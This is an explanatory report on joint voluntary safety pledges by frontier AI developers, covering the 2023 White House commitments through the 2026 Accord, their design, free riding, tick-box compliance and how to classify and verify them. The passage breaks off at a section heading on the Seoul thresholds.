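# Joint voluntary pledges by frontier AI developers: design, free riding and compliance

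## What joint pledges are and which ones AI developers have signed

A joint pledge is a public promise that several companies make in the same terms and that no law requires. Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed a series of these pledges, usually at a government's invitation. The pledges usually concern safety: how the companies will test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public what the models can do. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one such pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), with President Trump.

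A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time, so any list of frontier developers goes out of date as models improve. The first pledge text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of the industry's most powerful models, but newer models have long surpassed all four. Many signatories are not frontier developers. Adobe and Salesforce signed in 2023, and Nvidia, whose main business is the chips that AI models run on, has signed three of these pledges.

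### Pledge, company framework and law

These pledges are voluntary only in the sense that no statute obliges a company to sign and that a company breaks no law by abandoning its pledge. A company may still sign under pressure. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a newsletter essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Wildeford describes an implicit threat behind every such promise: a company that backslides risks public anger and then government action, provided someone is watching.

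A pledge is joint when all the signatories make the same promise. A company safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is one developer's own published set of rules for testing and restricting its models, and that developer can rewrite it alone. Joint pledges and frameworks often go together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies jointly promised that each would publish a framework, and they kept that promise with different sets of rules. Wildeford counted new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris summit, plus an update from Google DeepMind.

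Law differs from both because it binds companies that never agreed to it, and because a regulator or court can punish a breach. But a voluntary pledge may still have legal consequences. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary on the Accord from a free-market think tank, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue a company that breaks a public promise. Wildeford points to negligence suits, where courts ask what similar companies normally do; if most developers adopt a practice they once pledged, a developer without it may look careless. Both arguments are about what agencies and courts could do, and neither source cites a case against an AI developer that depended on a joint pledge.

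Some arrangements fall outside the definition because they are not public, so outsiders cannot hold companies to the terms. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about government review of frontier models. The outcome was again voluntary, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had kept the rules private.

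### Free riding and tick-box compliance

Two kinds of behaviour can make a joint pledge worthless while every name stays on it.

A developer free rides on a joint pledge when it benefits from others' compliance without complying itself, like a flatmate who agrees to take turns cleaning the kitchen, never does, and still cooks in it every evening. The shared benefit might be public trust, a lower chance of an accident that discredits the whole industry, or a government that feels less need to legislate. Complying takes staff and money, and slows releases.

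Tick-box compliance means satisfying the wording of a duty with as little effort as possible, without achieving its purpose. For example, a café worker who must initial a chart every hour to show that the toilets have been cleaned might initial all eight boxes at closing time and leave the toilets dirty. Joint pledges can allow this. In 2023 the signatories promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who report faults in AI systems, or include those systems in an existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. A company could add its chatbot to a programme built for ordinary software bugs, pay nobody for reporting dangerous answers, and still claim to have met the pledge's wording.

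The café worker is harder to catch than the flatmate because the café worker has paperwork. Anyone drafting a pledge has to consider both problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

### The parts of a pledge

Most pledges have the same few parts, although some of the parts are often empty.

The convener brings the companies together and announces the pledge. So far, conveners have mostly been governments. The convener usually also keeps the official list of signatories, which matters because companies can join later. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and added more organisations to it on 7 February 2025.

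The signatories are the companies that make the promise. Some pledges accept no new signatories after the day they are signed, while others let companies join later, on either the original terms or changed ones.

A pledge also sets out duties, and their wording affects how easily outsiders can check compliance. In the same 2023 text, the companies "commit to" testing, "work toward" information sharing and "prioritize" research. An outsider can at least ask whether a test took place, but would find it much harder to show that a company failed to work toward something. The duties also need a scope, meaning a rule for which models they apply to, because even a strong duty can have little effect if it covers few models.

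Deadlines make it clear when to check whether developers have kept a pledge. The 2023 White House text sets none for its individual duties. The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. Signatories of the Accord set their dates later. According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

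Reporting covers how outsiders learn what a company did. A company can report on its models without reporting on the pledge, and drafters easily confuse the two. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that only one of the eight commitments of 2023 required companies to publish anything about what they were doing, so a company could in principle honour the other seven without publishing anything. The Seoul signatories went further and promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except for details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

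Finally, joint pledges usually set no consequence for breach. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties and often no monitoring, and that the White House set up no way to monitor its own 2023 commitments. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it creates no new regulatory requirement.

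### The eight White House commitments of 2023

The first of these pledges is still the template. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, which the text groups under safety, security and trust. In shortened form the companies promised to:

1. Have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.
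2. Share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, by founding or joining a forum for the purpose.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and disloyal staff. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.
4. Give outsiders an incentive to find and report faults.
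5. Build watermarks or other marks of origin into AI-generated audio and images, and tools to detect them.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

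The commitments vary widely in how much they demand. The third commits a company to limiting access to model weights to people who need it for their jobs, running an insider-threat programme and storing the weights securely. The eighth only commits it to building useful AI. PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety* recalls observers noting at the time that many companies already did much of what they were promising. A company's present conduct therefore cannot by itself show that the pledge changed anything, though a promise to continue a good practice has some value when competition tempts companies to drop it.

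In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ee and O'Brien found that the commitments had no rule on when a company may release a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies. The commitment on marking AI-generated content covered sound and images but not text. The companies also promised to red-team their models and report the results, but the commitments did not specify how those results should affect the decision to release a model, so a developer could find and report a serious danger, release the model anyway and still comply fully.

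Where the July 2023 commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". No released model met that description on the day of signing. Which later models are covered depends on what "current" means. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, nearly every later flagship model is in scope. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, only models that take the lead are in scope, and a company in second place can release a very capable model without taking on any of the model-specific duties.

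Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, as listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most of them trailed the frontier, so the July clause might never have applied to them. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best, even if the company is well behind OpenAI. Neither wording covers a smaller, cheaper model that falls short of the company's best. The September text keeps the same eight headings but softens some of the language under them. Companies were to look at the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information only as privacy law and their contracts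 allowed.

Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records.

### The pledges that followed

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced an international pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with 16 companies, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) includes the substance of all eight White House commitments as existing best practice and adds a duty to publish a framework for severe risks. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

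Other pledges covered narrower subjects or addressed a different audience. Wang and colleagues list the G7's code of conduct, a Canadian code and a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse among the main voluntary measures in AI policy. In 2024, companies also signed an elections accord in Munich and a set of child-safety principles, and Chinese companies made their own commitments that December.

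By 2026 joint pledges also covered subjects other than the risks of AI models. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026) names eleven of the signatories, including four Indian developers. The usage data are meant to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*, so it seems generous to class these as safety commitments, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) does. In March seven companies promised that their data centres would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White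 House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). The Accord in September again addressed the risks of the models themselves.

| Date | Pledge | Convener | Who signed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | US government | 7 companies | Testing, security and public trust |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | US government | 8 more, 15 in all | The same, with a different scope |
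| 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 governments | A code for AI developers generally | Development of advanced AI |
| 2024 | Election accord, Munich | Munich Security Conference | Technology companies | Deceptive AI content in elections |
| 2024 | Child-safety principles | Non-profit groups | AI companies | AI-generated child abuse material |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | UK and South Korea | 16 companies; 20 from February 2025 | Severe risks from frontier models |
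| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | US government | Apple, 16 in all | As in the earlier rounds |
| December 2024 | Chinese industry commitments | Chinese industry alliance | Chinese AI companies | Safety practices |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian government | At least 11 companies | Usage data and multilingual testing |
| March 2026 | Ratepayer Protection Pledge | US government | 7 companies | Household electricity prices |
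| 29 September 2026 | The Accord | US government | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside audit and board oversight |

Adding up the second-to-last column would give a misleading picture of coverage, because some companies signed several pledges. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the July 2023, Seoul, New Delhi, electricity-price and September 2026 pledges.

### Why a pledge and not a law

The plainest reason for joint pledges is that they can be made faster than binding rules. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that such rules take time to get through a legislature. A pledge provides some accountability in the meantime. The Biden administration presented its commitments as a bridge to government action, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same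 ground.

A pledge can also apply across borders. No single legislature has authority over developers based in California, Paris, Seoul, Beijing and Abu Dhabi, but all of them could sign the same pledge at the Seoul summit. Wang and colleagues list this as an advantage of voluntary measures, along with the freedom to try different ways of meeting a goal and to aim at something other than minimising legal risk.

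Wildeford makes the more ambitious argument that pledges are how good regulation gets made. First, one company writes an internal policy. Governments and other companies then turn the idea into a joint pledge with broad goals. The companies find out by trial which practices are workable, and those become normal in the industry. If some developers still refuse to adopt them, lawmakers write them into law. He cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their own associations before the Federal Aviation Administration made them into rules. As a warning against skipping the trial stage, he cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose reviews can take more than four years and have delayed clean-energy projects it was never meant to obstruct. The Cato Institute makes the related point that the Accord lets companies choose their own auditors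 without waiting for the government to license any.

Critics answer that the sequence can stop halfway. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), writing as Mozilla's head of public policy, called the July 2023 commitments a handshake agreement with no penalty and no watchdog. She also objected that large technology companies had dominated the discussion while academics and civil society were largely absent. Some evidence for her doubts soon emerged. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They may have given it later, but nothing in the agreement let the institute require it.

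Even sincere signatories can fail to fulfil a pledge that depends on others. Wang and colleagues argue that voluntary measures are less likely than binding ones to move markets and reorganise supply chains, so commitments that need coordinated action may be less likely to succeed. For example, a watermark in a picture is of little use until the sites that display the picture read it.

The most consequential objection to pledges is that they displace law. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Legislators who can point to a signed promise may feel less urgency to act, and Wang and colleagues warn that the public may get the impression of significant action when companies have changed nothing.

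Events since then partly support both sides. President Biden followed the first pledge with an executive order on AI in October 2023. His successor's administration later withdrew the order, but never formally undid the voluntary commitments, which were meant as a stopgap until such measures were in place. In 2023 the White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", whereas the Accord's signatories agreed only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. An order of June 2026 had set up voluntary government review of models before release, but the Accord leaves the policing to the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this change as a move in the opposite direction,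 made amid mounting calls for regulation.

None of this shows that a pledge ever stopped a law. An administration that dislikes regulation would presumably have resisted it even without the Accord, in which case the realistic alternative to the pledge was nothing. The Cato Institute notes that the Accord resembles some proposals already before Congress, which might make the Accord easier to enact later. But the case for trying practices out first depends on having time to do so. Wildeford, who makes that case, acknowledges that aviation had decades to turn custom into law and could learn from each crash, whereas AI capabilities change within a few years and the worst accident might leave nobody able to write the next rule.

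## Sorting pledges into engagement, standard-setting and external assurance

Some promises in a joint pledge are much easier to fake than others, so it helps to identify the type of promise before judging whether a company has kept it. An engagement pledge is a promise to meet, share information, fund research or take part in a forum. A standard-setting pledge is a promise to adopt, publish or help write rules for the company's own practice. An external assurance pledge is a promise to let an outside body check whether the promised practice exists and works. These categories are a working division by function, not an established academic scheme.

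A clause can be classified by what a company could show as proof that it had kept it. Suppose developers worry that their models will help people break into computer systems. If they promise to tell one another about alarming test results, the proof is the messages they sent (engagement). If they promise to run certain tests before every release, the proof is a rule that their own staff follow (standard-setting). If they promise to let a government institute run the tests, the proof is the institute's findings (external assurance). One document can easily contain all three promises about the same danger, so each clause has to be classified separately.

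### Engagement pledges and the Frontier Model Forum

An engagement pledge requires a company to deal with others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and the pooling of resources as possible forms of voluntary coordination. For example, if one developer finds a jailbreak (a technique that gets a model past its safeguards) that also works on rival models, a quick warning protects everyone's users. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued more broadly that developers have less reason to race to the bottom when they exchange lessons and show one another that they follow shared norms.

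Staff time and membership fees are a minor burden for companies of this size. Telling a competitor about a flaw in one's own product is a bigger one, and so is the legal risk. Felstead argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even collaboration that clearly does good. The risk depends on what the companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 US policy statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies about exchanging technical data on threats but not about exchanging prices, costs, output or strategic plans. By analogy, a developer can describe a jailbreak to a rival more safely than it can discuss a release date. A member reluctant to share information can also use the legal risk as a respectable excuse.

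The main example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the White House commitments of July 2023. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the commitments but had not joined the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's stated aims include identifying best practices and enabling "independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". It has a fund for safety research, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share safety information with one another.

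An outsider can see who belongs to the Forum and what it publishes. In November 2026 it issued a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The scale has four components, each scored from zero to three:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
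- how many kinds of attack it opens up
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first component matters most and limits the overall rating in both directions, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is not very dangerous, however easy it is to use. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A common scale should make sharing more useful, because "critical" will mean the same thing to the company that sends a warning and the company that receives it. The scale also takes the Forum beyond engagement into standard-setting, although no company has to use it.

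Outsiders have a much harder time seeing how much the members tell one another. In the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, one commenter wrote that some industry groups are an easy way to get good publicity while others are powerful and independent, and did not know where the Forum falls. The commenter wanted to know how many full-time staff it has, whom they answer to, what its budget is, and how many employees at the member companies do Forum work as part of their jobs. These are good questions to ask about any engagement body, and knowing that a sharing agreement exists does not answer them.

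There is some evidence that Forum members behave better than non-members. When Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, high scorers tended to belong to the Forum. But they also tended to be early signatories, and a company that already spends heavily on safety is presumably more likely to help found a safety forum. The scores therefore don't show whether membership itself improves behavior. The evidence from other industries is more encouraging. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) find that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power.

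A company can nominally comply with an engagement pledge by sending someone to every meeting, using the other members' warnings to fix its own models, and reporting nothing in return. This is the simplest form of free riding, and the public would probably never learn of it. The other members might, but they have little reason to embarrass a company they want to keep in the forum. The forum could partly remedy this by publishing how many warnings each member sent during the year, without the contents. A member that sent none would find that hard to explain, although members could still pad their totals with trivial reports.

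### Standard-setting pledges and the proposed standards body

A standard-setting pledge requires a company to follow a rule. The company may write the rule itself, as each Seoul signatory promised to do in its own framework, or adopt one that several companies share. Writing the rule is easy, but following it is hard when it conflicts with the company's commercial interests, for example when a finished model fails a test and the company must delay its release while a competitor goes ahead.

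Outsiders can read a published rule, compare it with other companies' rules and notice when it changes. They can also read companies' reports on their own practices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), at least 20 developers have published reports on how they identify, measure and reduce risks and secure their data, under a voluntary framework set up by the G7. But each company writes its own report, so a reader can learn that a developer claims to test for biological risks without learning whether the tests were any good or whether anyone in charge looked at the results.

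The easiest way to comply in name only is to publish a document with no binding content. A company that writes "we will take appropriate measures if a model poses serious risks" can do almost anything afterwards without breaking its word. It has less freedom if it writes "we will not release a model that fails this test until a second team has confirmed the fix". Either sentence would satisfy a duty to publish a framework if there were no requirements for the framework's contents.

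A company can also publish a strict rule and loosen it later. Under the Seoul text, as recorded in AGORA, signatories' approaches "may evolve" as the science does, provided that they explain the changes publicly. Some freedom to revise is sensible, because nobody in 2024 knew which tests would still be informative two years later. But the company alone judges whether its explanation is good enough. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in ways that outside observers described as weakening several commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose a consequence. It still gives companies some credit for being able to correct themselves, rating voluntary commitments "strained" rather than "failing" on that point.

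Shared rules would stop each company from writing an easy rule for itself. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI in an essay. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began talks on creating a standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

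The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, in a fuller account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose companies both later signed the Accord. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

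By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not announced a launch by early December. Most of what is known about the design comes from unnamed people quoted in that one report, so the details may well change.

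According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The last task may be the most useful for judging the older pledges, because a promise to red-team a model means little until someone decides how many testers will take part, what access they will get and how long they will have.

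The working group had not yet decided who could join the authority, or whether it would test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre, which some members thought lacked the resources for the job. Stan adds that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Without any, it might produce only advice. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* lists the usual reasons companies adopt industry standards, including incorporation into law, market competition and the need for credibility, and notes that one could regard AI standards without a legal mandate as mere guidance.

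Who writes the rules matters as much as whether anyone enforces them. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that private standards are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI where ideal governance is out of reach. Their argument is about standards that emerge from open processes with many kinds of participants, and three developers negotiating in private do not yet fit that description. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models (whose weights anyone can download) would probably escape the first round of assessments but could come under the rules once their models reached thresholds that the authority itself would set. Some people in the industry therefore fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing its standards.

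李 also reports a more general doubt from a former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry about a risk by founding an organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The three developers' promise to build the authority is for now an engagement pledge, since it has produced only talks. It would become a standard-setting pledge once they agreed to follow the authority's rules.

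### External assurance pledges

*The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses "assurance" to cover impact assessments, audits, certification and other ways of providing evidence that a system is legal, ethical and technically robust. A company can do some of these alone, so a clause counts as external assurance only if someone outside the company does the checking and is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

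External assurance pledges demand the most from a company. It has to give outsiders time with its models, and perhaps with its records and staff, at the busiest point before a release. It risks leaks of commercial secrets or of the dangerous information that the test was meant to find. It also risks a bad result, and this risk makes the pledge informative because a company that expects to fail has a reason not to make one.

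Outsiders can usually find out who carried out a check, and sometimes what the checker concluded, but finding out what the check covered takes more effort. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched several assessment schemes for AI. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes one that tests finished applications such as chatbots and can measure whether their answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic language. A company that passed could truthfully say that an independent body had assessed its chatbot, although the assessment would not have shown whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

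The usual way to comply in name only is to give an outside evaluator too little access. Suppose a developer gives an outside team three days with a chatbot, through the same interface customers use, and no information about its safeguards. The team finds little, and the developer announces that external experts found no serious problem. Timing can have the same effect. Ee and O'Brien observed that the 2023 commitments did not say whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that might change during further training. Proposals to embed evaluators inside developers, with access much like an employee's, are partly meant to address these problems.

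Good access for outside testers is not enough if companies don't act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, compulsory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, the evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise".

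Assurance can also fail because the checker is weak. The US government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer could give this centre everything it asked for and the public would still learn nothing about the model. An assurance clause should therefore specify what the checker will publish as well as what the company will give it access to.

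### Older ways of sorting voluntary codes

Writers on corporate responsibility often sort voluntary codes into statements of principle, reporting schemes and certification. All three exist in AI. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI on 4 December 2026, with representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic present. The G7 framework is a reporting scheme, and the British Standards Institution sells certification.

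Certification corresponds closely to external assurance. Reporting falls under standard-setting, because the company follows a rule about what to publish but assesses its own compliance. Principles are difficult to classify. One of the ten says that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and it is hard to think of evidence that would prove a developer had kept or broken it. Such a clause fits none of the three types until somebody attaches an action to it. Attending the launch is not a promise either.

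The older way of sorting pledges has no obvious place for engagement. That is reasonable for a code on how clothing companies treat their workers, since a company can follow it without talking to the others. But it is a serious gap for frontier AI, where much of the hoped-for benefit comes from developers warning one another.

Sorting by instrument can also hide the difference between following a standard and proving that one follows it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) divides AI standards into four practical categories, one of which covers how an organisation manages itself. The report's example of this category is ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to assign roles, run a process for managing risk and keep improving it. A developer that promises to follow this standard has made a standard-setting pledge, while one that promises to obtain a certificate for it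 has made an external assurance pledge.

Other scholars treat voluntary schemes as clubs and rank them by how closely they monitor members and how severely they punish breaches. A scheme of any of the three types can rank high or low. An engagement forum could expel members who never share anything, while an assurance scheme might have no penalty for a company that fails its audit. A drafter needs both classifications because the type of clause determines what evidence to look for, and the strength of the club determines what happens when that evidence shows a breach.

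### Classifying the eight White House commitments

The 2023 commitments are a good test of the method because they cover so much. The first commitment contains two different promises, so it takes up two rows.

| Commitment | Type | What an outsider can observe | Compliance in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming by the company's own staff | Standard-setting | The company's account of its tests | Running a brief test that cannot affect the release |
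| 1. Red-teaming by outsiders | External assurance, in a weak form | Who took part, if the company says so | Choosing friendly testers and giving them little access |
| 2. Sharing information on dangers | Engagement | Membership of a forum | Attending without sharing |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Standard-setting | Very little, unless a theft becomes public | Writing a security policy that staff ignore |
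| 4. Rewarding outsiders who find faults | External assurance, in a weak form | The published terms of the programme | Leaving the most serious faults out of the terms |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | Standard-setting | Marks in the product's own output | Using a mark that disappears when someone edits the file |
| 6. Reporting on each significant new model | Standard-setting | The report | Describing capabilities at length and failures briefly |
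| 7. Prioritising research on societal risks | Engagement | Papers and grants | Relabelling research already under way |
| 8. Developing AI for large social problems | Engagement at most | Products and announcements | Relabelling ordinary products |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The fourth commitment counts as assurance because a bug bounty lets outsiders look for faults, but they can examine only what is visible through the product, and the company decides which reports to reward. The eighth commitment is little more than a principle. It appears under engagement because it calls for research effort and sets no rule that anyone could break.

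The table also shows that outsiders can tell little about how well a company meets one of the most demanding duties, protecting its model weights. A company that spends heavily on this looks much the same from outside as one that does not, until someone steals the weights. Publishing the details of the defences would help thieves. The only workable evidence may come from a trusted checker who reports only whether the protections meet a stated level, and the 2023 text did not provide for such a checker.

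Wang and colleagues' scores fit the idea that engagement pledges are easier to keep than pledges of external assurance. At least 14 of the 16 companies earned the point for working with industry peers and standards-setting bodies, but only eight earned the point for external red-teaming. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, was among the eight that missed it. The scores rest on what companies had made public, so some of those eight may have hired outside testers without disclosing it, though undisclosed testing would have given the public no assurance.

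Later pledges mix the types too. The Seoul commitments combine a published framework (standard-setting) with external red-teaming (external assurance) and a promise to work toward information sharing (engagement). In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, joined six governments in signing the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the companies agreed to give early warnings, which is engagement. They also agreed to follow common technical standards, to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, to monitor and report on their systems, and to shut systems down when things go wrong. These are all standard-setting. The disclosure and reporting are not external assurance because the companies describe their own models.

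Only the signatories' promise to permit some independent testing of their models counts as external assurance. Most of its value depends on how they interpret "some", since a signatory could claim to have kept the promise by letting a university team test one old model for an afternoon.

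## Deciding whether the pledge covers catastrophic risk or conduct

The harm that drafters want to prevent affects how much evidence of compliance can prove. In the first White House commitment of 2023, companies agreed to test their models for both bias and help with biological weapons. Testers can measure bias by giving a model a thousand job applications and recording how it treats them. For weapons help, they have to estimate the chance of an event without observing it, since nobody wants it to happen even once.

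A pledge on catastrophic technical risk covers rare, very large harms that could arise from a model's capabilities, for example if the model helps someone develop biological weapons or its developer loses control of it. A conduct pledge covers how a company behaves or how people use its products now, and might commit the company to labelling synthetic media or blocking abusive images.

### Six differences

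| | Catastrophic technical risk | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| How often failure occurs | Perhaps never, until the worst case | Often daily |
| Whether outsiders can see it | Rarely before the harm | Often, because people publish the output |
| Who bears the harm | Potentially everyone | Particular people, many of them not customers |
| Whether compliance delays a product | It can delay or cancel a flagship model | It usually changes or removes a feature |
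| How quickly experience corrects the rule | Slowly, through tests and near misses | Within months, through complaints and counts |
| How far one defector undoes the others' effort | Almost completely for misuse, less for accidents | The same |

A pledge on catastrophic risk is hard to enforce mainly because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless developer runs a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe every year and a careful one runs no risk at all. The careless developer has a better than 98% chance of matching the careful one's clean record over three years, and about a 60% chance over a century. Anyone judging compliance therefore has to look at what the company does before any disaster, because the absence of disasters is almost no evidence of care.

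Conduct failures are much easier to count. If an image generator produces a forbidden picture in one of every hundred attempts, a journalist who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The journalist needs an account and some time, but not the company's cooperation.

The victims differ too. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can complain, sue or talk to a reporter. But she probably never used the tool that made it, so she can't punish the company by switching to a competitor. The victims of a catastrophe might include people in countries that have no AI developers and had no say in the pledge. No company could compensate all the victims.

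A catastrophic-risk pledge may require a company to hold back its best model while rivals sell theirs. Few conduct duties are that burdensome, but the difference in delay is smaller than it first appears. Some conduct duties, such as removing certain images from the training data, must be met before training starts, and others take away a feature that customers like.

One defector can do the most damage when somebody is looking for the weakest safeguard. If only one of twenty developers fails to block help with weapons, a person who wants that help will use that developer's model. One defector matters less for accidents. If twenty developers each run the same small risk of losing control of a model and nineteen eliminate theirs, the total risk falls by about 95%, provided the last one doesn't become more reckless.

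The distinction between misuse and accident also applies to conduct. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate will go to whichever tool makes one, and The 19th (2024), a news outlet, reports that specialised "nudify" apps are often the preferred tools. But a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date mostly misleads its own users, so other developers' efforts still protect theirs. A drafter worried about defectors should ask whether the danger is misuse or accident before asking how large it is.

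### The Seoul commitments and their thresholds

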